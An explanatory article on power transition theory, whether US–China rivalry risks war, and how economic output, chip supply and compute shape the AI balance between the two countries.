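# The US–China power transition and the governance of AI

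## What are a power transition and a two-power order?

A power transition is a period in which a rising state approaches or passes the strongest state in overall capability. Scholars of international relations have studied such periods since the 1950s, mostly to learn when they end in war, and the case they now discuss most is the rise of China relative to the United States. A two-power order is an arrangement in which two leading states set or enforce rules together. A US–Chinese version covering world affairs in general is informally called the "G2". China could catch up with the United States without the two countries forming such an arrangement. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant to both subjects because Washington and Beijing treat it as a source of national strength and might either settle the rules for it jointly or fight over them.

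### Power and its ingredients

The political scientist Robert Dahl defined power in 1957 as one party's ability to make another do something it would not have done anyway. The textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* explains that this definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a country would have done if others had left it alone. Most scholars therefore measure capabilities, meaning what a state has to work with. Kenneth Waltz, an influential Cold War-era theorist, listed these as population and territory, natural resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. Of these, debates about the United States and China focus mostly on population, economic output, political capacity and military force.

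Output usually means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. GDP alone overstates the power of poor, populous countries, whose people consume most of what they make and leave little for a government to spend on weapons or research. One remedy is to multiply GDP by GDP per person, which gives extra weight to richer economies. In *Assessing the Power of Nations*, Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) doubt that poverty is the real obstacle, since North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam but mobilised its people better. They argue that a measure should capture political capacity, or how well a government can draw on the society it rules.

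Their own measure starts with a statistical model that estimates the most tax a government could collect, given such things as the country's mining, farming, exports and level of education. They compare this estimate with what the government actually collects, then multiply the result by an index based on life expectancy to get a score between 0 and 1. Power is GDP times this score. A state with a GDP of $20 trillion and a score of 0.5 would rank equal to one with $12.5 trillion and a score of 0.8. A fairly obvious weakness is that voters who choose low taxes lower the score just as an incompetent tax office does, although their government might be able to raise a great deal of money in a war.

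Military force is also hard to weigh because it is partly a product of the other ingredients. A. F. K. Organski, who founded the study of power transitions, thought output alone was a good enough guide because leaders can turn money into arms when they feel threatened. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, keeps military spending as a separate test. That test leaves Japan and Germany out of the great powers, since they have large enough economies but seem unlikely to build the forces. Giving military force too much weight produces worse errors. The Composite Index of National Capability, a long-established average of six demographic, economic and military indicators, shows the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, when the Soviet economy was falling behind technologically. Fisunoglu and colleagues trace the distortion to the huge share of resources that Moscow put into its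 military. Whether one country has passed another therefore depends on the measure used.

### The leading state and its challenger

Organski set out power transition theory in 1958 and later developed it with Jacek Kugler. The theory begins from a hierarchy of countries, as Tammen, Kugler and Lemke explain in *Power Transition Theory*, whereas many theories of international politics begin from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Positions in the hierarchy shift because countries grow at different rates.

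In power transition theory, the leading state is called the dominant power. According to *Beyond Peace and War* (Rauch, 2015), the theory holds that this state designed the international order to suit its own interests and convictions, and that it defends the order partly by force and partly through international organisations in which it and its allies hold a disproportionate share of the votes. The dominant power and its allies also receive most of the order's benefits. A challenger is a rising state that is becoming strong enough to contest the dominant power's position.

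Parity is rough equality of power between the leading state and its challenger. By a common convention, it begins when the challenger reaches 80% of the leading state's power. The threshold matters to the theory because a much weaker challenger would expect to lose a fight over the rules, and so has reason to wait.

A dissatisfied state wants to change the existing international rules and its place under them. Power transition theorists think the danger of war is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger reaches parity with the leading state, but that a satisfied challenger may overtake it peacefully. The popular version of the theory leaves out dissatisfaction and holds that every rising power ends up fighting. Rauch thinks this version also leads to bad policy, because opposing a satisfied rising state may turn it against the international order.

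Rauch makes two amendments to the theory. First, a state can become the most powerful in material terms but decline to lead, as the United States did when it had the largest economy but kept its distance from European politics. He calls this a power transition only in the broader sense; the narrower sense also requires the will to use the new power to shape the international order. Second, he questions the assumption that the leading state is by definition satisfied with the order. Orders change, and so do the interests of the states that built them. Writing in 2015, Rauch thought the United States had arguably defied the norms of its own order many times over the preceding decades. The United States, as well as China, may therefore be dissatisfied with the current order.

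### Bipolarity, blocs and joint order

Three conditions tend to go under the one phrase "a bipolar world", and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Bipolarity, strictly, is a distribution of power in which two states far exceed all others. The term implies nothing about how the two behave, and it does not require them to be equally powerful. The Soviet economy at its peak was only about 44% the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union sustained a rivalry that took up much of the United States' diplomatic and military effort for decades. Lind shows that such gaps are normal. She took the states that historians agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and compared each one's GDP, decade by decade, with that of the leading state. The median was 27%, and the middle half of the results fell between 17% and 45%. She concludes that the debate over whether China will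 overtake the United States uses the wrong benchmark, since a state can compete seriously long before it draws level. This does not refute power transition theory, which concerns a fight for the top position, but it does mean that a world can be bipolar with no power transition under way.

Two hostile blocs form when other countries align with the two strongest. Political scientists call this polarisation, or bipolarisation where there are two camps. From 1955 the American-led NATO alliance and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact divided most of Europe into two armed camps. *Bipolarity and Bipolarization in the Cold War Era* (Rapkin, Thompson and Christopherson, 1979) measured the distribution of power separately from the clustering of states into blocs. It found that military power stayed bipolar throughout 1948–1973, while clustering fell from high to moderate to low and, on the paper's indexes,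 had vanished by 1972. That last result depends on how the indexes were constructed, and both alliances lasted many years beyond 1972. The decline is still good evidence that two powers can dominate without the rest of the world aligning behind them.

A two-power order requires the two powers to act together. In 1967 Washington and Moscow presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to the other negotiating states, and the treaty that followed bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. They did this while backing opposite sides in Vietnam, so such an order does not depend on friendship. It can also be limited to one field. Two governments might agree on rules for one dangerous technology while still competing over nearly everything else, without forming anything like a G2.

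The classic account of such management is Hedley Bull's *The Great Powers and International Order* (1977). Great powers, in Bull's words as quoted by the academic website E-International Relations, "manage their relations with one another in the interest of international order". Bull also held that they are great powers partly by right and not merely by strength, so their standing depends on what other states will accept. Strength alone does not produce such management, and Bull later grew disenchanted with both superpowers, calling them the "great irresponsibles". The American theorist Hans Morgenthau thought bipolarity made a confrontation between two gigantic blocs possible but also offered some hope of regulating it.

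*A bipolar world is taking shape* (Tan, 2026), a column published during the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, also distinguishes between the arrival of a two-power system and the two governments' ability to manage it. Tan thinks the two countries' growing dominance makes managing their rivalry more important and cooperation more difficult.

### Why AI counts as power

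An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training, in which engineers feed it very large amounts of data and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings to improve its outputs. A frontier model is one of the most generally capable models at a given time. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, names the US companies Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation in the field. Leading Chinese developers include Alibaba and DeepSeek.

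Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres, where developers link thousands of them into clusters. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images and which perform many simple calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. Because so few firms can do this work, a government with influence over them can restrict a rival's supply of chips far more easily than its access to published ideas or skilled programmers.

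The link from compute to capability rests on what researchers call scaling laws: a model's performance rises at a predictable rate as its size, its training data and its compute increase. If the pattern holds, the country with more chips can expect better models. Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance at about 75% in May 2025 and the Chinese share at about 15%. He is careful to add that some researchers doubt scaling will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its official word for AI in general, which is a much looser sense.)

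Governments have economic and military reasons to care about AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the ability to automate labour could become the basis of economic competitiveness, and that a state might use AI to dominate its rivals militarily. Automation affects a country's power because its output depends less on how many workers it has when software can do their jobs.

Officials in both countries have thought this way for years. China's national AI plan of July 2017 called for the country to catch up by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030, according to Brookings's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*. A US national commission on AI warned that the country's technological predominance was under threat and called it "the backbone of its economic and military power". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk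 Factor* (2022) quotes this phrase and warns that such talk can itself feed the sense of an arms race and discourage precautions. Other governments have begun to seek "AI sovereignty", or control over their own chips, data centres and models. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which sets out a model of this competition, starts from the assumption that AI becomes an instrument of national power as it improves. Much of the policy debate shares this assumption, though it is more a forecast than a measurement.

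AI also differs from earlier strategic technologies in who pays for it. Nuclear physics and space exploration relied mainly on public money. By Segal's figures, the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The government therefore depends on companies that understand the technology better than its regulators do. In China, the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it, though their interests do not always match the state's.

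### AI governance and the balance of power

AI governance means the rules for building, selling and using AI. Many are domestic, such as a law requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Governments also control trade, chiefly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or transferring goods, software or technology to foreign users. States can also make agreements with one another, from a joint statement of principles to a treaty with verification, which is how each party checks that the other is complying.

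*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) expects theories based on power to be especially useful in explaining how contests between great powers affect where and how governments regulate AI. It also includes interests and ideas as explanations, which matters because a government may loosen a safety rule out of fear of a rival, because companies lobbied for it, or because officials never believed in the danger.

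The other causal question is the reverse, how AI affects the shift in power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that scholars tend to treat AI as one more capability, like ships or missiles, when it may affect the demographic, economic and political sources of all of a state's power. The argument is conceptual and does not establish how large the effect is or which country gains more. In practice the two questions are hard to separate. For example, Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China because of the balance of power, and the restrictions may then change that balance.

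## Do power transitions usually lead to war?

Many of the power transitions of the past five centuries ended in war, but no one can give a reliable rate. There have been too few transitions, and scholars disagree too much about which to count. The best-known figure comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who identified 16 cases and judged that 12 ended in war. He called the danger "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who traced the Peloponnesian War to the rise of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Scholars had been studying the question for almost sixty years before Allison's 2017 book, *Destined for War*, and their theories differ over which side attacks and when.

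### How a transition might become a war

In *World Politics* (1958), Organski expected the challenger to attack before overtaking the leading state, to speed up its rise and then rewrite the international rules so that its benefits matched its strength. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler concluded instead that the challenger attacks after overtaking. In a 2000 book, Tammen and others again put the greatest risk before the overtaking. All three versions assume a dissatisfied challenger. Jack Levy, a specialist in the causes of war, traces these revisions in *Roundtable XII-2* by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020), a collection of reviews of Steve Chan's critical book *Thucydides's Trap?*. He considers the timing unresolved.

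The timing of the war affects who has a reason to start it. A weaker challenger has reason to wait until it is stronger, and Organski himself called an early attack "foolish". The leading state can foresee this, which gives it a motive for preventive war, a war that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Tammen and his co-authors replied that a leading state would not do this, because it would break its own rules and unsettle its allies. Levy finds the reply unpersuasive. He doubts that a declining state would worry much about broken norms, and he sees no reason why its allies should mind them more than the prospect of a new dominant power. J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory in the same roundtable, cites statistical work by Douglas Lemke in which attacks by the leading state were unlikely compared with attacks by a challenger after the transition.

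Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) leaves open which state attacks. In his account, a rising state's power comes to exceed its prestige, its territory and its influence over the rules. The two leading states compete for allies until the world has divided into two camps. A crisis or even an accident can then set off a hegemonic war, a general war that decides who leads. The peace settlement reflects the new distribution of power. Gilpin also allowed that states might adjust peacefully. Yuan-kang Wang, another contributor to the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, thinks Allison's idea has much more in common with this theory than with Organski's, since Allison also leaves open who starts the war. Sparta, the established power, started the Peloponnesian War.

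Dale Copeland reversed Organski's account in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that the state that starts a major war is typically the strongest military power, once its leaders believe that a steep decline is coming and that they cannot stop it. If there are several great powers, this state needs a marked military advantage because it may have to fight a coalition, but if there are only two, a state that is merely equal to its rival may risk war. In a commentary on preventive war, Levy places Gilpin and Copeland among the theorists who give preventive motives a central role. He adds that when war starts this way, the main issue is power and the particular disputes are secondary.

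In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley worry most about a challenger whose rise is stalling. Years of fast growth have raised its ambitions and alarmed its neighbours, who begin to band together against it. When growth slows, its leaders may decide to take what they can by force before they lose the chance. Brands and Beckley apply this argument to China, which implies that the risk of war could reach its highest point even if China never overtakes the United States. The motive is the same as in Copeland's theory, but here the challenger has it. One difficulty with the argument is that leaders have to recognise their country's peak at the time, when a slowdown may look temporary.

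All these accounts assume that leaders are fairly calculating. Chan thinks envy, resentment and arrogance, as well as fear, help turn a shift in power into a war. Levy agrees that such emotions could explain why some rising states attack too early and some declining ones take extraordinary risks, which is hard to explain by calculation alone.

### What the historical counts show

The data behind *The War Ledger*, archived as *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (Organski and Kugler 1986), include only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 and the two world wars. These were selected as conflicts in which major powers took an active part, made an all-out effort to win or stood to lose territory or population. *The War Ledger* measures power by national output and compares pairs of states over periods of roughly twenty years. Among the strongest contenders,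 war broke out in five of the ten pairings in which one state was overtaking the other, and in none of the ten without overtaking.

On those figures, an overtaking looks close to a necessary condition for a great war, but half of the overtakings happened without one. The five pairings come from at most four wars, so at least one war is counted more than once and the evidence is weaker than it appears. The test also covers only half of the theory, because it leaves out whether the challenger was dissatisfied.

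Chan objects to the choice of wars, since neither France and Prussia in 1870 nor Russia and Japan in 1904 were fighting over Britain's position at the head of the global order. Levy agrees, and he also rejects the broader claim that great powers fight only during transitions, since Chan lists many wars between them at other times. Lemke addressed the problem of scope by treating regions as having their own hierarchies, in which a local challenger can overtake a local leader. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, counted this among the research programme's real advances, although they saw signs of decay in its handling of when wars start, who starts them and why.

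Rhamey argues that critics attack a cruder theory than the one researchers now hold. The current theory's core claim is that parity makes war more probable, and he says later studies of many more countries have consistently confirmed it. That evidence deserves weight because it does not rest on only four wars. However, most of the added cases concern smaller states, so applying the findings to the United States and China requires a large extrapolation.

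Allison's project, based at Harvard's Belfer Center, went further back. According to the center's *Resources and Methodology* page, the researchers looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. They relied on leading historians to identify the cases, and counted as war any military conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year. The center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists the 16 cases they found. The four peaceful ones are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the Cold War, and the rise of Germany within Europe since 1990.

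One criticism is that the cases may be biased toward war, because historians are more likely to describe a rivalry as a clash between a rising and a ruling power if it ended in a famous war than if it faded away. The Belfer Center answers that it avoided this bias by collecting every case. This would be a good answer if the list were complete and the rule for inclusion clear, but the Center concedes on the same page that there is no agreed measure of national power, and it invites readers to propose further cases.

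The coding also raises doubts. In the Belfer Center file, the Dutch Republic is still the dominant sea power after the wars of 1652–74 that supposedly illustrate England's challenge. The file counts Japan's separate wars against China and Russia as one case. The Habsburgs appear in three consecutive cases, and France, their opponent in one, seeks an alliance with the Ottoman Empire against them in another, so these cases are hardly independent. Even if all 16 cases were independent, 12 wars would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 93% for the underlying rate of war.

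Graduate students and faculty at New York University's Graduate School of Arts and Science (NYU GSAS) repeated Allison's exercise and found 21 cases. They set aside three that were mainly dynastic or religious. Of the remaining 18, 12 (67%) ended in war. Removing Allison's dynastic and religious cases in the same way leaves ten wars in 14 cases (71%). The rate therefore stays similar even when the list of cases changes a fair amount. But each list has two cases under the rules-based order that followed 1945, and none of them ended in war. The replication attributes this partly to nuclear deterrence and economic interdependence, though two cases are far too few to establish that.

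A stricter definition leaves far fewer cases. Chan regards America's overtaking of Britain, which was peaceful, as the only clear power transition in history. Levy would add England's replacement of the Netherlands as the leading commercial and naval power, and France's replacement of Spain as the dominant power in continental Europe by 1648. Both involved long wars. By this count, war accompanied two of three transitions. That is close to the NYU rate, but three cases are too few to support any forecast.

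Allison's percentage also lacks a comparison group. Great powers often fought each other between 1500 and 1945, whether or not one was overtaking another. Showing that a transition adds to the danger would require the rate of war among similar pairs whose relative power was steady. *The War Ledger* attempted such a comparison, so it is the better test despite its tiny sample. Allison says his purpose is practical, and according to the Belfer Center's *Destined for War* page, the book is meant to prevent the predicted future.

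### The trouble with measuring dissatisfaction

Power transition theory expects a satisfied challenger to rise peacefully, so applying it requires a way to measure a state's satisfaction before a war breaks out. Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, examined the measures researchers have used. The most common compares countries' alliances, on the assumption that a state with the same allies as the leading power shares its interests. But states with strong common interests may not bother to sign an alliance. Another measure is a military build-up, which a satisfied state may also undertake if a neighbour is arming. A third is the interest rate a government pays to borrow. Lenders may charge more because they expect a war, but satisfied states can end up in wars too.

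Greve and Levy propose examining what leaders thought they deserved, especially in status, and whether they believed they were getting it. They applied this approach to the Sino-Japanese War of 1894–95. Japan resented its place in an East Asian order centred on China and wanted European powers to recognise it as an equal. It had several earlier crises with China but chose war only after reaching parity. The study is careful and supports the theory's combination of parity and dissatisfaction, but it relies on a single case that the researchers chose because it suited their purpose.

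Scholars reach opposite conclusions about whether China today is revisionist, meaning intent on changing the existing order. Chan finds the evidence that Beijing wants to overturn the status quo inconclusive and considers the United States more revisionist, especially under Donald Trump's first administration. Wang points out that the answer depends heavily on the definition. Chan counts a state as revisionist only if it tries to change the rules, so Chinese expansion in the South China Sea does not qualify, whereas Gilpin treated a state's attitude to the division of territory as the most important sign. Rhamey adds that peaceful conduct is weak evidence that China accepts the status quo, since it may have left Taiwan alone only because an amphibious invasion is extremely difficult.

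The theory may also influence the behaviour it describes. Chan fears that leaders who expect a clash will act in ways that produce one, and the international relations scholar Ayşe Zarakol thinks a faulty prediction can still come true if enough decision-makers believe it. Wang disagrees, since a warning can just as well make leaders careful. Leaders do know of the idea. Kennedy, writing for the History Channel's website, quotes Xi Jinping asking Trump in Beijing in 2026 whether their countries could "transcend the so-called 'Thucydides Trap'".

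### Britain's two challengers

Around 1900, Britain faced two rising powers. It went to war with Germany in 1914 and gave way to the United States. The theories lead to different expectations about the two relationships.

| Theory | Britain and Germany before 1914 | Britain and the United States around 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Power transition theory | A dissatisfied Germany attacks as it reaches parity | A satisfied United States overtakes peacefully |
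| Gilpin | Two alliances harden until a crisis sets off a general war | Peace, if Britain yields prestige and influence in time |
| Copeland | Germany, the strongest army, strikes before Russia outgrows it | Britain wants to stop the rise but lacks the military means |
| Brands and Beckley | An encircled Germany fights before its chances worsen | The United States expands as growth slows, but no coalition surrounds it |

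According to the Belfer Center file, Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% in 1860 to 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. Germany also began building up its navy, which frightened Britain and pushed it towards France and Russia. Germany was a dissatisfied challenger that had caught up with Britain, so Organski and Kugler would expect the war that followed.

The decisions of 1914 fit their theory less well. Levy notes that the naval race was practically over by 1911–12 and that relations between London and Berlin had improved. German leaders feared Russia more than Britain. They expected the Russian army to outnumber theirs by three to one by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would let it mobilise in two weeks. Germany's war plan assumed that Russia would need six weeks, which would have left time to defeat France first. Many German leaders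 therefore argued for war while they could still win. Germany behaved as Copeland describes a state behaving when it fears decline.

The same evidence gives some support to Brands and Beckley, who use Germany as a leading example. Germany's military position had peaked relative to Russia and France, but its industry had hardly stalled and by 1914 made twice as much steel as Britain's. The case therefore supports their thesis about encirclement better than their thesis about economic slowdown. Gilpin's account also fits the case well, because the two alliances turned a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a general war, but it is less useful for explaining why this happened in 1914 and not during an earlier crisis.

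Allison replies that Germany had two overlapping rivalries, one with Britain and one with Russia. That is fair as history, but it makes the case awkward to code. The Belfer Center entry lists Russia as a supporter of the ruling power, then describes it as a rising power that Germany feared. With so much freedom to assign the roles, almost any great-power war could be made to fit. A related objection to power transition theory is that the United States already had the world's largest economy by 1914, so Germany was not overtaking the strongest state. Rhamey answers that it makes little sense to include American power in Germany's calculations when the United States stayed out of the war until 1917.

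The American transition was larger and began earlier. US output passed Britain's in the 1870s and the whole British Empire's by 1916. In January 1896, during a dispute over Venezuela's border, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, warned his finance minister that war with America in the near future had become more than a possibility. Over the following years Britain conceded one issue after another, including territorial disputes in Canada and Latin America, fishing rights and control of the future Panama Canal. The Admiralty quietly stopped counting the American fleet when it worked out how many battleships Britain needed.

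Levy thinks the peaceful transition between Britain and the United States is a problem for Thucydides's Trap but not for power transition theory, because the United States arguably liked the existing order and only wanted a larger share of its benefits. Tammen and his co-authors credit the two countries' similar institutions, British investors' profits in America and America's distance from European affairs. Chan thinks the United States was much less satisfied, since it expanded its territory and used the Monroe Doctrine to tell European powers to keep out of the Americas. If he is right, power transition theory should have predicted war. British concessions may also partly explain why the United States was content, in which case its contentment cannot fully explain the peace.

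Salisbury regretted that Britain had not intervened in the American Civil War in the 1860s, when he thought it could have reduced the United States to a manageable size. He did not expect another such chance. Britain therefore had the preventive motive that Copeland describes, but by the time it became pressing, Britain had no prospect of winning. In 1904 the head of the Royal Navy told his minister that a war with America would end in overwhelming defeat and that planning for one was a waste of time. Germany was also building a fleet just across the North Sea.

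Britain also had less to lose by accommodating the United States than by accommodating Germany. It could surrender its position in the Western Hemisphere and remain secure at home, but if it let Germany dominate the continent, one hostile power would control the coast opposite its own. From this history, Chan recommends that Washington accommodate China, including by reducing its support for Taiwan. Britain's concessions came partly at the expense of Canada and Venezuela, and American concessions would come at the expense of Taiwan's 23 million people, most of whom do not want to join China.

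### Transitions between nuclear powers

None of the wars in these historical counts was fought between two nuclear-armed states. In a February lecture, *What explains increasing risk of military conflict*, the Stanford political scientist Fearon (2026) argues that this undermines the usual comparison, and that the stories told by Allison and the realist theorist John Mearsheimer "don't work as stated". The United States and China share no border and have no territorial dispute with each other, and neither can plausibly invade the other. A major war could destroy both. Their nuclear weapons protect them from conquest whatever happens to their economies, so it is unclear why a change in relative wealth should make either fear for its territory.

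Fearon thinks the risk of war has grown, and he attributes this to disputes that have little to do with either country's territorial security. One source is the conflict between autocracy and democracy. Autocrats constantly worry about rebellion, and American support for democratic movements and for the overthrow of several dictators persuaded them that the American government would welcome their fall. They therefore see the United States as the revisionist power. The other source is nationalism, above all China's claim to Taiwan. Fearon thinks this claim is sincerely held and is also a way for the Communist Party to justify its rule.

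These disputes give each side a reason to arm. China hopes to become strong enough around Taiwan to win without fighting, while Taiwan, the United States, Japan and Australia hope to deter it. A compromise is difficult because, after what happened in Hong Kong, Beijing cannot credibly promise to respect Taiwan's autonomy. Theorists call this a commitment problem. As the military balance shifts, one side may think its chance to act is about to pass. Fearon stresses that none of this makes war certain. The build-up could lead to stable deterrence, or Trump might decide that Taiwan is not worth defending.

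Allison's partial answer, as Wang quotes it, is that a transition creates stress in which even "ordinary flashpoints of foreign affairs" can start a large war, even if no one plans to invade California. Taiwan could be such a flashpoint. Fearon's argument still weakens the idea that the overtaking itself causes war. If he is right, the military forces in the western Pacific matter more than which country has the larger economy, and settling the Taiwan question would remove much of the danger even if China kept growing.

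*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful. It argues that a major war between the US and China is unlikely and predicts a long contest instead, with tariffs, sanctions, rival institutions and perhaps proxy wars. One reason is nuclear weapons. Another is that modern conventional weapons, in the paper's view, favour defence, so leaders can no longer believe in the quick victories that European governments expected before both world wars. Smaller countries today are also reluctant to join military blocs, which would weaken the process by which, in Gilpin's theory, rival alliances spread a local crisis.

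Their historical precedent is the end of the Cold War, when the distribution of power changed completely without a great-power war. The precedent is imperfect because the Soviet Union collapsed without overtaking anyone. It shows that a nuclear-armed state can decline peacefully, but it is not an example of one accepting a rival's rise to first place. They also accept that deterrence cannot rule out limited or accidental conflicts, and they mention a possible large war over Taiwan. If American forces took part, it is hard to see how that would stay short of a major US–China war.

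The two arguments conflict most directly over weapons. Fearon, drawing on work with Andrew Lim, says that current forces in the western Pacific create large incentives to strike first, whereas He and colleagues see technology as a restraint. Both could be correct about different stages of a war. Defenders may have the advantage once an invasion fleet sets out across the Taiwan Strait, but in the opening hours, the side that first hits the other's ships and airfields gains a great deal. In a crisis, each government might attack because it feared the other was about to, even if neither expected to conquer anything beyond Taiwan.

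## Is China overtaking the United States?

Depending on the measure, China has already overtaken the United States, is some way behind, or has been slipping back. Its economy is about a third larger than the American one after adjusting for China's lower prices, but less than two-thirds as large without that adjustment. In AI, the best published Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months, but the United States has acquired roughly seven times as much computing power as China.

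### Counting national power

The usual way to compare two economies is to convert the output of both into dollars at market exchange rates. This shows what each could buy on world markets, including oil and imported chips. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for lower prices in China than in the United States. It is the better guide to what a government can get at home, such as soldiers, engineers and concrete.

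GDP at market exchange rates can change a lot even when real output does not. *Bipolarity is Back* (Kupchan 2022) put Chinese output at 71% of American output in 2020, cited a forecast of 74% for 2021 and noted that many sources expected China to move ahead within two decades. By 2025 the ratio had fallen to about 63%. China's economy had grown faster in real terms throughout, but the ratio fell because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices hardly rose, and the yuan weakened.

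Neither version subtracts the cost of feeding, schooling and policing a population. Michael Beckley, who co-wrote *Danger Zone*, tries to do so in "The Power of Nations" (2018) by measuring net resources, which are what a state has left after paying for production, welfare and security. Nobody has recorded these costs consistently over long periods, so he approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. He found that this product predicted the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP alone did. Nineteenth-century China, for instance, had a larger economy than either Britain or Japan but lost wars to both.

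The table applies these measures to the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates. The last row uses the Composite Index of National Capability, the six-part average that once put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States.

| Measure | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP at market prices, 2025 | 63% |
| GDP at PPP, 2025 | 134% |
| GDP × GDP per person, at PPP, 2025 | 44% |
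| GDP × GDP per person, at market prices, 2025 | 10% |
| Composite Index of National Capability, 2007 | about 140% |

The second and third rows use the same data but rank the two countries in opposite order. Beckley's proxy multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which is the same as squaring GDP and dividing by population. China's GDP at PPP is 1.34 times America's, and its population is 4.1 times as large. Squaring 1.34 gives 1.80, and dividing that by 4.1 puts China at 0.44 of the American level. To match the United States on this measure, China would need about twice the American GDP, since the square root of 4.1 is roughly two.

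The formula is crude. Under it, a worker who produces less than half the national average lowers the country's power, even though that worker adds to output and may pay tax. It can also understate the power of a government that concentrates its money on missiles or chips while much of the country stays poor. But the formula corrects for a real tendency to overrate large, poor countries, and the Composite Index overrates them badly. The index's indicators are total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military personnel and military spending, so it gives great weight to size and almost none to technology. It put China well ahead of the United States in 2007, when Chinese output at market prices was about a quarter of the American figure.

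The gap between the two countries is wider in military spending than in output. Kupchan puts China's defence budget at 32% of the American one in 2020, and the ratio was about the same in 2024. He also counts at least 65 American bases overseas and one Chinese base, in Djibouti. Near Taiwan, where China can use most of its forces and the United States only some, he sees a trend towards parity. China gained fastest in research spending, which rose from 47% of the American level in 2010 to 84% in 2019.

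### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. It also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, which shows how much weaker the average Chinese chip is.

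The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because so little information is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of compute based on a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a Chinese total of some 2 million. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, puts the world total at 17.1 million, so even the top of the smuggling range would lift China's share only to about a sixth. Counts by location also exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

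China is further behind the United States in producing AI chips than in its stock of them. In a study of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the processing speed of an H100, so the company's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's total, or 6% under the study's most generous assumptions. The comparison leaves out other Chinese designers, so it understates China's output somewhat, but it also leaves out Nvidia's American competitors. Stanford HAI attributes just over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

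Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a processor quickly enough to keep it running. The company has been using up stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. American export controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are a large part of the reason.

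Huawei does better on some other comparisons. Assuming a price of $20,000 for its newest chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's, Epoch AI finds that the two offer about the same memory speed per dollar, which matters for some kinds of work. Huawei also links 384 chips into one tightly connected system, against 72 in Nvidia's. Its software problems are harder to fix. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and badly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years.

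China generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice the American total, and it builds new power stations much faster. This helps it run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it has a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a shortage of chips limits it before a shortage of power does. The electricity advantage would matter much more if Chinese factories overcame the memory problem.

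### Researchers, money and use

Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented ones. The American advantage seems to be shrinking. TIME cites a Stanford analysis which found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1, the model that surprised American companies in early 2025, had never left China to study or work. Fudan University, summarising the 2026 AI Index, notes that America's ability to attract AI talent from abroad has declined markedly.

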